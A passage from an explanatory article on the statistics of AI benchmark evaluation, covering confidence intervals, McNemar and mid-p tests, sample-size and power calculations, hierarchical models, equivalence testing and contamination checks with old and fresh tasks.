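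*evalstats* reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says this limit is only loosely based on the simulations. It also reflects how badly the correction for biased AI graders works with very few human grades. For a single pass rate, the Wilson interval remains valid well below 15 tasks, though it may be too wide to be useful. For example, a model that solves three of an olympiad's six problems has an interval of 19% to 81%. Reporting that range does no harm, and it discourages readers from relying on the 50% figure.

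The Wilson formula also requires a single pass or fail result for each task. *evalstats* includes a version for repeated attempts, but Arawjo has left its validation for later work. For partial credit scored from 0 to 1, Arawjo recommends a t interval calculated on a transformed scale, which keeps the interval within that range. Its coverage was about 95% at every sample size from 15 to 100.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for repeated attempts and tests it on AIME, HMMT and BRUMO problems. Each problem gets its own posterior, and the evaluator adds attempts until the interval for the overall score is narrow enough. Because extra attempts can make this interval as narrow as the evaluator likes, it describes benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy. Stopping when an interval looks good also requires some care, because ordinary confidence intervals assume that the number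 of tasks was fixed in advance.

### Where Miller and Bowyer disagree

Miller recommends the normal approximation for all benchmark scores and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases, provided the test has a "large number of questions". Miller does not say how many that is, but separately suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on the size needed to detect a 3-point difference. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions. So they and Miller agree from about a thousand questions upwards and disagree about smaller sets, which Miller's examples mostly leave out.

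The normal and Wilson intervals gradually converge as the test gets larger. For a score of 90%, their ends differ by 4 to 5 points on 30 tasks, 1.5 points on 100, half a point on 300 and less than 0.2 points on 1,000. The smallest test in Miller's worked example is HumanEval, with 164 programming problems and an invented score of 83.6%. The normal interval for that score is 77.9% to 89.3% and the Wilson interval is 77.2% to 88.5%, a difference that would rarely change anyone's conclusion.

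Whether the normal interval is reliable also depends on how many tasks the model misses. On any set of 15 or more tasks, the interval runs past 100% if the model misses one, two or three, and has zero width if it misses none. A benchmark of 1,000 questions is therefore still too small for the formula if the best model fails only two. This supports Bowyer and colleagues' decision not to name a size above which the normal approximation is safe. They argue that evaluators may as well use the better methods everywhere, since these are just as easy to apply and do no worse on large sets. That argument is hard to fault for a single pass rate, because Wilson's formula takes one line of code and nobody has to decide whether the sample is large enough.

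### Related tasks

None of the four formulas accounts for related tasks, such as several questions about one passage. Miller's clustered standard errors do, but the resulting interval is still a normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues tested this interval on simulated sets of 10, 30, 100 and 300 questions in groups of five, so the smallest set had only two groups. Each group's success rate varied around the model's overall rate, by an amount that differed between simulated models.

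On the small sets, the clustered normal interval fell short of its nominal coverage. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson also failed, because they treated 30 questions in six groups as independent. Only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups had the right coverage at every size. It draws thousands of candidate pairs of overall rate and scatter from the prior, weights each pair by how well it fits the number of correct answers in each group, and takes the interval from the weighted rates.

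The Bayesian method's result is weaker evidence than it looks because the method assumed the same process that generated the data. An evaluator with six real groups of questions does not know how success rates vary between groups. The failure of the other methods is a firmer finding. A cautious evaluator can bound the effect of grouping by counting each group as one task. Suppose 30 tasks consist of three variants of each of ten ideas, and the model solves all variants of eight ideas and none of the other two. The appropriate Wilson interval is then the one for 8 of 10, 49% to 94%.

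### Borrowing strength across tasks

Evaluators often have several small sets, for example ten tasks each in chemistry, coding and planning. Analysing each set separately gives three very wide intervals, while pooling them hides real differences between subjects. Hierarchical models are a compromise between the two. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework for fitting these models to AI test results in *HiBayES*, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. They intend it especially for tests with fewer than about 20 results each, since a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

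In a simple version, the chance $p_i$ of solving task $i$ in subject $s$ follows

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + u_s, \qquad u_s \sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau^2)$$

Here $\beta_0$ sets the model's overall level, $u_s$ is how much easier or harder subject $s$ is for the model, and $\tau$ measures how much subjects differ. The logarithm keeps the chance between 0 and 1. Because all the $u_s$ come from one distribution, results in each subject influence the estimates for the others, which statisticians call partial pooling or borrowing strength.

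Suppose a model solves 9, 8 and 4 of 10 tasks in each of three subjects, or 70% overall. The standard error of each subject's score is about 14 points. If true rates differ between subjects by only about 10 points, most of the gap between 40% and 70% is probably luck. A rough calculation that weighs these two sources of variation raises the estimate for the weakest subject from 40% to about 60% and lowers the estimate for the strongest from 90% to about 76%. The estimates move less if subjects differ more or each has more tasks.

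The approach needs more assumptions than a Wilson interval. The analyst has to choose a distribution for the results, a formula for how subject, difficulty and other factors combine, and a prior for every unknown quantity. The subjects also have to be similar enough that results in one help estimate performance in another. With three subjects, the data contain little information about $\tau$, so how far the estimates move depends largely on the prior. Partial pooling can be dangerous when an evaluator is looking for one harmful skill among many harmless ones, because it pulls an unusually high score towards the rest.

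*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with simpler methods on two question-answering tests and one test of AI agents. As the amount of data changed, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning moved a quarter as much as those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This stability is useful, but pulling estimates towards a common value makes them steadier even if that value is wrong. Arawjo, by contrast, considers these models hard to fit to small sets. The *HiBayES* documentation says the software is for analysts who have already explored their data and know which models might suit it.

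A Bayesian analysis is particularly helpful when a decision depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer who becomes concerned once a model solves 25% of tasks, and they point out that it makes no sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. A posterior gives the probability that the model's true rate is above the threshold. With a uniform prior and no pooling, a model that solves 7 of 30 tasks (23%) has a 47% chance of having a true rate above 25%, and one that solves 9 of 30 has a 77% chance. The developer can decide in advance what probability would trigger action.

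### Claims that a model cannot do something

After 0 successes in 30 tasks, the normal interval is the single point 0%. A useful claim of inability needs an upper limit instead, and since only that side matters, the evaluator can put the whole 5% error there. The one-sided 95% limit is the rate $p$ at which $n$ failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 30 tasks the limit is 9.5%, and the rule of thumb $3/n$ gives 10%. So a model that fails all 30 could still be able to solve almost one such task in ten.

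| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tasks needed if the model solves none |
|---|---|
| Solves less than 10% | 29 |
| Solves less than 5% | 59 |
| Solves less than 1% | 299 |
| Solves less than 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single success raises the total number of tasks needed to keep the upper limit at 1% to 473. The exact limit is safer here than the one-sided Wilson limit, which is only 8.3% for 0 of 30. A model with a true success rate of 9%, above the Wilson limit, would fail all 30 tasks 5.9% of the time, slightly more often than the nominal 5%.

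The same calculation applies to claims that a model never makes a particular mistake. GPT-6 Astra made no such mistake in 168 responses to false statements, so the upper limit on its error rate would be 1.8% if each response counted as a separate task. Some statements were repeated, so the limit for new statements is higher.

A low success rate can still matter when someone can try many times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

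$$1-(1-p)^K$$

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. This matters for tasks where success is easy to recognise, such as breaking into a computer, because an attacker can ignore the failures. The limit of 9.5% after 30 failures is, by definition, the success rate at which another 30 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. Failure on all 30 attempts therefore offers little reassurance about someone who can make 30 more.

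Two models with the same average success rate can benefit differently from repeated attempts. A model may average 1% because it has a 1% chance on every task, or because it always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others. With 100 attempts per task, the first model would solve about 63% of the tasks at least once, and the second would still solve only 1%. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to run each model on the same tasks repeatedly. The usual measure is pass@K, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $K$ attempts. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a hierarchical model for its interval and say they do not know how best to construct a non-Bayesian one.

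Repeated attempts also cannot replace new tasks when the claim is that a model is unable to do something. If a model fails ten times at each of 30 tasks, the 300 failures put an upper limit of 1% on its average success rate on those tasks. But the results are also consistent with the model always solving as many as 9.5% of all tasks of the same kind. Both limits apply only to the instructions, tools and time that the model had in the test.

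### How many tasks a given width requires

Before the test, an evaluator can turn the normal formula round to find the number of tasks that gives a margin of $\pm w$:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

| Expected score | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 385 |

The normal approximation is good enough for planning at moderate scores. For 80% on 62 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 68% to 88%, also about 10 points either side of its midpoint. At higher scores, the table understates how far the interval extends below the score. For 90% on 35 tasks, the Wilson interval reaches down to 76%, 14 points below the score. An evaluator who can't predict the score can plan for 50%, which requires the most tasks.

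Related tasks multiply the number of tasks needed for a given margin by the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one. Miller found a ratio of 1.88 for a mathematics test in ten languages. At that ratio, a margin of ±5 points around a score of 80% requires about 870 tasks instead of 246.

Even 246 unrelated tasks are hard to collect. At its August 2026 pace, MathArena would need more than four months to collect that many, which is longer than it keeps any set in use.

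## How many tasks it takes to compare two models

An evaluator needs at least 32 tasks to reliably detect a 20-point lead of one model over another if the models solve around 80% of the tasks. A 10-point lead takes about 126 tasks, and a 5-point lead about 500. These numbers assume that both models attempt the same tasks and that the evaluator compares their results task by task. If each model had its own set of tasks, each set would have to be about twice as large.

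### Tasks that only one model solves

Suppose model A solves 26 of 30 tasks and model B solves 20 of the same 30. Several patterns of per-task results could produce these scores, and the strength of the evidence that A is better depends on which pattern occurred.

| Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Both fail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.031 |
| 18 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.109 |
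| 16 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.180 |

Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, don't help to show which model is better. McNemar's test, published in 1947, therefore uses only the tasks on which the models disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is a coin toss that either model could win. If A wins $b$ of these tosses and B wins $c$, with $b$ larger than $c$, the exact p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{j=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{j}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

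We multiply by 2 because an equally lopsided result in B's favour would have been just as surprising. Statisticians also call this calculation a sign test. A 5-0 split gives $2 \times 1/32 = 0.0625$, and a 6-0 split gives $2 \times 1/64 = 0.031$, so the exact test can't reach the usual 5% threshold with fewer than six disagreements. A model that solves all 30 tasks is therefore not significantly better than one that solves 25. Two models that miss fewer than six tasks between them can't differ significantly either, so most comparisons can't reach significance on contests where the best models score 97%.

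The test also applies to the 53 research results on which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol by 25 proofs to 19. If Sol proved nothing that Opus missed, the split is 6-0 and the lead is significant. If Sol proved one result that Opus missed, the split is 7-1 and p rises to 0.070. With five such results, the split is 11-5 and p is 0.21. The totals don't show which case applies, so comparisons are much easier to check when evaluators publish results for each task.

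Two models can disagree on many questions and still be equally accurate. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested whether methods that make a model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. They first ran the same small Llama model several times on about 25,000 questions, changing nothing or only the hardware and software. Even at temperature zero, rounding errors in the computation switched 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers between right and wrong. They then compared two compressed versions with the original. Each disagreed with it on about 9% of questions. For one version, the disagreements split almost evenly, and its accuracy was unchanged. For the other, only the original was right on about 1,240 questions and only the compressed version on about 1,040, which is very strong evidence of a small loss of accuracy (0.79 points).

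Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the test, without the factor of 2, because they only want to know whether the compressed model is worse. A 5-0 split then gives p = 0.031. The one-sided test is valid if the evaluator chose the direction before seeing the results. An evaluator who would have reported a win for either model needs the two-sided test.

When each model makes several attempts at a task, its score can be a fraction, such as three out of four. McNemar's test no longer applies, but a permutation test does. A computer swaps the two models' scores on a random selection of tasks, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one. Kübler and colleagues found that when results are only right or wrong, the permutation test gives almost the same p-values as the exact version of McNemar's test.

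### Exact and mid-p tests

The exact test is stricter than it needs to be. Its p-value moves in jumps, such as from 6.25% to 3.1%, because the number of disagreements is a whole number, so the real false positive rate is well below 5%. The mid-p version corrects this by subtracting the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. For a 5-0 split, this gives $0.0625 - 0.03125 = 0.031$, so the split narrowly fails the exact test but passes the mid-p test.

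*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions for medical studies, calculating false positive rates in 9,595 situations with 10 to 100 pairs. With 10 to 30 pairs, the average false positive rate was 0.9% for the exact test and 2.1% for the mid-p test. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, although no theorem guarantees this. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, the exact test needed an average of 49 pairs and the mid-p test needed 43. Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact test. Arawjo, after simulating AI tests of 15 to 100 tasks, also recommends mid-p.

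| Tasks only B solves | Tasks only A must solve (exact) | Tasks only A must solve (mid-p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 |

The mid-p version of the test always requires one fewer win. Evaluators should choose which version to use before running the evaluation, because on a small test set one task can change the conclusion.

A p-value doesn't show how large the lead might be. For that, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary win for each model before applying the usual formula. With $\tilde b = (b+1)/(n+2)$ and $\tilde c = (c+1)/(n+2)$, the 95% interval for the lead is

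$$\tilde b - \tilde c \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde b+\tilde c-(\tilde b-\tilde c)^2}{n+2}}$$

For a 6-0 split on 30 tasks, which is a 20-point lead, the interval runs from 3 to 35 points. The true difference could therefore be very small or very large, even though the lead passes both tests. In Arawjo's simulations, this method was more reliable in the worst cases than the Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues proposed for paired results. No bootstrap method reached its nominal coverage on paired pass-or-fail results, even with 100 tasks.

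### Miller's sample-size formula

Before a test, the evaluator has to decide how small a difference is worth detecting and estimate how much the measured difference will vary by chance. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\dfrac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A}+\dfrac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The large bracket is the variance of the difference on a single task. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between A's and B's solve rates varies from task to task, and it is small if the same tasks are hard for both models. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the variation between attempts at the same task, and they contribute less when the results are averaged over more attempts, $K_A$ for A and $K_B$ for B. If the bracket is $V$, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is $\sqrt{V/n}$.

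The rest of the formula comes from the two error rates. To keep false positives at 5%, the evaluator accepts a lead only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is $z_{\alpha/2}$. A true lead of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because chance is as likely to push the measured lead below the line as above it. For 80% power, the true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which is $z_\beta$. The smallest true lead that the test detects with 80% power, called the minimum detectable difference, is therefore

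$$\delta = (1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

Solving this for $n$ gives Miller's formula, in which the first bracket comes to about 7.85.

In Miller's first example, variation between attempts is zero, $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and the difference to detect is 3 points, which requires 969 tasks. But $\omega^2$ should be 1/12, which requires about 727 tasks, because Miller assumes that the two models' solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of 1/3. The error overstates the number of tasks needed and hardly affects Miller's advice that a new test should have about 1,000 questions.

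Miller's second example has 198 tasks and adds variation between attempts, with $\sigma_A^2 = \sigma_B^2 = 1/6$. Ten attempts per task instead of one reduce the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, a set of 30 tasks does much worse:

| Attempts per task by each model | Minimum detectable difference on 30 tasks, $\omega^2 = 1/9$ | The same with $\omega^2 = 1/12$ |
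|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 points | 33 points |
| 4 | 23 points | 21 points |
| 10 | 19 points | 17 points |
| Unlimited | 17 points | 15 points |

So even an evaluator with unlimited computing power could not reliably detect a 10-point lead on 30 such tasks.

### Tasks needed at 80% accuracy

Miller's evenly spread solve rates are an invented case, and a pessimistic one for single attempts. For real tests, Wang's rule puts the variance for two similar models with one attempt each at about $p(1-p)$. At 80% accuracy that is 0.16, and Miller's formula gives the following:

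| True lead | Tasks, if both models attempt the same ones | Tasks per model, if each has its own set |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 32 | 63 |
| 10 points | 126 | 251 |
| 5 points | 502 | 1,005 |
| 3 points | 1,395 | 2,791 |

The table assumes a two-sided test with a 5% false positive rate, 80% power, one attempt per task, and unrelated tasks that are a fair sample of the tasks the claim covers. At accuracies near 50%, the variance is 0.25 and every number in the table rises by more than half. Related tasks raise the numbers further, and Miller gives a version of the formula for that case.

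A single contest is thus too small to detect any but very large leads. An evaluator can detect smaller leads by pooling the disagreements from several contests into one McNemar test, as Kübler and colleagues do with several benchmarks. The four final-answer contests in MathArena's 2025 study had 130 problems in total, enough to detect a lead of about 10 points at 80% accuracy. Pooling works best if the better model leads on every contest, because a large advantage on one contest is diluted if the model has none on the others.

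The least certain assumption is the variance, which depends on how often the two models disagree. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives the formula in terms of the disagreement rate $d$:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a 10-point lead, this gives 92 tasks if the models disagree on 12% of tasks, 155 if they disagree on 20% and 233 if they disagree on 30%. The test uses only the tasks on which the models disagree, but more disagreement makes the same lead harder to detect because the wins are split more evenly. If A is 10 points ahead and the models disagree on 12% of tasks, A wins 11 disagreements for every one that B wins. If they disagree on 30%, the ratio is only two to one, which chance could more easily produce.

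An evaluator can estimate the disagreement rate from a pilot or from older tests on which both models have results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can understate the variance, so that a test seems large enough when it is too small. For example, if two models disagree on two of ten pilot tasks, the Wilson interval for their disagreement rate runs from 6% to 51%, so it is safer to plan for a range of rates.

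Tasks on which two models never disagree make a comparison longer without adding information. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and found that it got 5,604 of them always right or always wrong. Removing those questions cut the set by almost half but kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the original model and two compressed versions. Trimming a test this way works for comparing many variants of one model. With new tasks, nobody knows beforehand which ones two models will disagree on. A score on the trimmed set also wouldn't show how many ordinary questions a model can answer.

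### Where the formula fails on small sets

All these formulas assume that the measured difference follows a bell curve. Wang considers that assumption reasonable above about 100 tasks, so the table's 20-point row, which calls for only 32, is doubtful. A variance of 0.16 and a 20-point lead can occur together only if the models disagree on 20% of tasks and the stronger one wins all of those. On 32 tasks, it would win 6.4 on average, and the exact test requires six wins for a significant result. The chance of getting at least six is 64%, below the intended 80%. The mid-p test requires five, which gives it about 80% power. With the exact test, an evaluator would need about 38 tasks to reach 80%.

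In practice, the weaker model usually solves a few tasks that the stronger one misses. If the stronger model wins on 24% of tasks and loses on 4%, the lead is still 20 points, but the formula requires 47 tasks. The 32 in the table is therefore close to a best case. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) found a similar problem in contamination detection, where the textbook formula was miscalibrated at the sample sizes it recommended.

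Simulation can estimate power without relying on the bell curve. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend that evaluators write down how often they expect each model to be the only one to succeed, generate thousands of simulated test sets with those rates, and run the planned test on each. The power is the share of sets in which the test detects the lead. The simulation takes minutes on a laptop and should come before the real test, because a power calculation based on the observed difference only restates the p-value.

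### What low power does to published results

A comparison with low power often misses real improvements, and the differences that do reach significance are too large on average. On a small test set, a small true lead can be significant only if chance has enlarged it. Chance also sometimes reverses the lead, so that the worse model appears significantly better. Statisticians call these type M (for magnitude) and type S (for sign) errors.

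Card and colleagues give the example of a model that is truly 2 points better than its rival on a test of 500 items, where the two disagree on 10% of items. The comparison has about 25% power. The standard error is 1.4 points, so only a measured lead of about 2.8 points or more is significant, and every significant result in the model's favour overstates the true lead, by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the average factor falls to 1.1.

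The effect is much stronger on 30 tasks. With the variance of 0.16 used above and the normal approximation, the results are as follows:

| True lead | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant gap | Significant gaps that favour the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 17 points | 22% |
| 5 points | 11% | 18 points | 4% |
| 10 points | 28% | 19 points | 0.2% |
| 20 points | 78% | 23 points | almost none |

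Whatever the true lead, a significant gap on 30 tasks averages around 20 points, so its size is a poor guide to the size of the true lead. Significant gaps have to be large because the smallest gap that can reach significance in McNemar's test on 30 tasks is five tasks (17 points) with mid-p and six (20 points) with the exact test. Collins, in *Type S and M errors*, gives nearly the same figures for a true effect of 2 points and a standard error of 8: an eightfold exaggeration and a 24% chance that a significant result points the wrong way.

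This matters most when developers publish significant wins but not ties, because readers then see mainly the exaggerated gaps. The best remedy is to test both models again on new tasks, where a gap that was large because of luck will usually shrink.

Card and colleagues studied how common low power was in language research using GLUE, then a standard collection of language tests. On its three smallest test sets, the claimed gains were well below the minimum detectable difference. On MRPC, which has 1,725 items, a new model had to beat the best existing one by 1.6 points for 80% power, but papers claimed an average gain of 0.6 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they collected had adequate power. Most of the papers reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues had to use other results to infer how often the models disagreed.

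Low power remains common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight sets of prompts that evaluators use to test whether a model produces harmful output. If a new version cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of detecting the improvement ranges from 15% on a set of 250 prompts to 59% on a set of 2,100. A two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts per model to reach 80%. Several of the sets are large enough to put an upper limit on a single model's harm rate, which is easier than comparing two models.

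*JudgeSense* (2026) studied how much AI graders' verdicts depend on the wording of their instructions. On three of its four grading tasks, 36 of 68 individual results came from samples too small to detect an effect of the reported size, so the study bases its main conclusions on pooled results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

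### Harder tasks instead of more tasks

Many tests of AI agents are small because each task takes a long time to write and run. Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, has fewer than 100 tasks. Wang suggests that people accept such small tests because a model can't guess the solution to a really hard task, though it can get many of 100 multiple-choice questions right by luck.

If a model solved an important open problem, a sample of one would be enough, because nobody expected it to succeed. But Wang points out that the model will probably fail such a test, and the evaluator will then learn almost nothing. If models often succeed, the tasks were not that special, and the usual sample-size rules apply.

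In a sign test, the difficulty of the tasks doesn't change how strong the evidence is that one model is better than another. If two models have each solved some hard tasks, one could build new models that answer each task by copying one of the two at random. Two such copies would be equally good, but their scores would differ by chance as much as if they had been guessing on easy questions. A 6-0 split, where one model solves six tasks that the other fails and the reverse never happens, has the same p-value on olympiad problems as on school arithmetic. If one model solves a famous problem and another fails, the split is 1-0 and p is 1. The success is impressive and shows that the model can solve the problem, but it is poor evidence that the other model is weaker in general.

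Harder tasks reduce the number of tasks needed when they widen the gap between models. Suppose two models score 97% and 95% on an easy test and 60% and 40% on a hard one. Wang's rule requires about 750 tasks to detect the 2-point lead but only 49 to detect the 20-point lead. The larger gap accounts for the entire reduction, since the variance is greater on the hard test. If both models fail the harder tasks, or if the gap stays at a few points, the evaluator still needs hundreds of tasks.

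Wang also suggests getting more information from each task. Human interviewers learn a lot from a few hard problems because they watch how the candidate works and can tell reasoning from memory. An AI test usually reduces hours of work to a single pass or fail. Grading the intermediate steps could help, but it could also introduce more grading errors, and Wang doesn't measure how much it would reduce the number of tasks needed.

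### Showing that two models are equal

Small tests often miss a real gap between two models, so "no significant difference" does not mean that the models are equally good. Kübler and colleagues note that a compressed model that narrowly passes their test may still have lost some accuracy.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026) studies how an AI system's stored memories drift between models. Removing ambiguity from the memories changed one measure by only 0.009 on 172 items, which was not significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.033 or larger. The paper concludes that the data fit a small real effect at least as well as no effect, and that telling the two apart would take 10 to 15 times as many items.

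An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the models differ by at least a chosen margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. With a margin of 5 points, the evaluator tests this assumption with two one-sided tests, one against A leading by 5 points or more and one against B doing so. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that the models are within 5 points of each other. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has its own 5% error rate.

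To find the number of tasks, suppose the models really are equal. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the measured difference. For 80% power, the measured difference may stray too far in either direction only 10% of the time, and 10% of a bell curve lies beyond 1.282 standard errors on each side. The margin therefore has to be at least $1.645 + 1.282$ standard errors wide. At 80% accuracy, with a variance of 0.16 as before,

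$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2 \times 0.16}{0.05^2} \approx 548$$

It takes about 550 tasks to show that two equal models are within 5 points of each other, slightly more than the 502 needed to detect a 5-point lead. If one model is truly 2 points better, the number rises to about 1,100, because the true difference is only 3 points below the 5-point margin, which leaves less room for chance error.

Developers of a cheaper model often need to show only that it is not much worse than the original, since they wouldn't mind if it were better. A single one-sided test is enough, and it takes about 400 tasks if the margin is 5 points and the models are truly equal.

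With 30 tasks, the 90% interval extends about 12 points either side of the measured difference, so even identical scores can't show that the models are within 5 points of each other. To have 80% power to show that the models are within a given margin, that margin would have to be about 21 points. The interval is narrower when the models solve mostly the same tasks, but even if their results match on every task, the 90% Bonett-Price interval runs from −7 to +7 points, which is still too wide for a 5-point margin.

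## Testing for contamination with old and fresh tasks

A model that scores 90% on an old contest and 80% on a new one may have seen the old problems in training, but chance or a harder new contest can also produce such a drop. To reliably detect a true drop from 90% to 80%, an evaluator needs about 197 tasks in each set. With two 30-problem contests, an evaluator can reliably detect only a drop of about 26 points or more.

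The test compares one model's scores on two sets of tasks, one from before its training cutoff and one from after. Because the sets contain different tasks, the evaluator can't compare results task by task. If the old contest happened to include several easy problems, nothing in the new one cancels their effect, so the variances of the two scores add up. For true solve rates $p_1$ on $n_1$ old tasks and $p_2$ on $n_2$ fresh ones, the standard error of the fall is

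$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

The rest follows Miller's reasoning for two models. For 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the true fall $\delta$ has to be 2.80 standard errors. With $n$ tasks in each set, squaring and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{\delta^2}$$

For a fall from 90% to 80%, this is $7.85 \times (0.09+0.16)/0.01$, or 197 tasks in each set. If there are so many old tasks that the old score has practically no error, its term (0.09) drops out and 126 fresh tasks are enough.

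| True fall | Tasks in each set | Fresh tasks if the old set is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 683 | 401 |
| 90% to 80% | 197 | 126 |
| 90% to 70% | 59 | 42 |
| 90% to 60% | 29 | 21 |

The figure of 26 points for two 30-problem contests uses the variances for scores of 90% and 80%. This is slightly too low, because a fresh-task score in the low 60s has a larger variance, which raises the figure to 29 points. An evaluator who decided in advance to look only for a fall could use a one-sided test, which lowers the number of tasks needed from 197 to 155 and the original 26 points to 23.

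In many cases the old set can't grow. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and if a model's success rate on them is 90%, the smallest detectable fall would be 15 points even with unlimited fresh problems. Repeated attempts at each task don't help much either, because differences in difficulty between tasks don't cancel. If unlimited attempts narrowed the interval by 14%, as for the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study, the number of tasks needed would fall only from 197 to about 145.

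### How much a leak can raise a score

Suppose a model would solve a share $p$ of the old tasks without having seen any of them, and has memorised the answers to a random share $m$. Its score on the old tasks is then

$$p + m(1-p)$$

If a model would have scored 80% without contamination, memorising half the old tasks adds only 10 points. Memorising a fifth adds 4 points, and detecting that takes about 1,445 tasks in each set. For a weaker model, memorising a fifth could raise the score from 30% to 44%, which takes only 183 tasks in each set to detect. Comparing old and fresh tasks is therefore least sensitive for the strongest models, because they would have solved most of the leaked tasks anyway.

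Two tests from 2024 made comparisons of old and fresh tasks popular. One was GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems commissioned by Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company. They matched these to GSM8K, a widely used public test, on features such as the share of problems that people solve and the number of solution steps. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the scores of most leading models hardly fell. With over 1,200 problems in each set, the smallest detectable drop at 80% accuracy is about 4.5 points, so the study could detect drops that a comparison of two contests would miss.

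LiveCodeBench, by Jain and colleagues, collects programming contest problems with their publication dates, so anyone can split them at a given model's cutoff. Several models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, did worse on the later problems.

### Other reasons for a fall

A statistically significant fall in score from old to fresh tasks makes chance an unlikely explanation. To attribute the fall to contamination, the evaluator also has to assume that the two sets are equally difficult, that the fresh tasks really are new, that the model's stated training cutoff is correct, and that nothing else relevant changed over time.

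Equal difficulty is the hardest of these to defend. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts grade three models' proofs for 145 olympiad problems on a scale from 0 to 7. They call the dataset ProofBench. All three models averaged lower on problems from after their cutoffs. The largest fall was that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2.73 to 1.72, which the team describes as significant. But its fresh set consists of only 29 problems, all from 2025, and none of them come from Putnam, the US and Canadian undergraduate contest on which the models did best. Leaving out all Putnam problems changes the results considerably:

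| Model | Old problems | Fresh problems | Fall, all contests | Fall without Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 29 | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI o3 | 92 | 53 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 98 | 47 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Without one contest, Gemini's fall would be a fifth smaller and DeepSeek's would be twice as large. Ma and colleagues report no standard errors for these differences. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, the standard errors for the full set are 0.4 to 0.5 points, and only Gemini's fall is close to statistically significant.

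The results for single contests are even more erratic. On the six problems of the 2025 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after both models' cutoffs, Gemini averaged 1.0 and o3 averaged 5.2. In earlier years, both had averaged between 2.8 and 4.2 on this contest. Gemini's average therefore fell by 2.1 points while o3's rose by 1.5, and a common change in difficulty cannot explain both.

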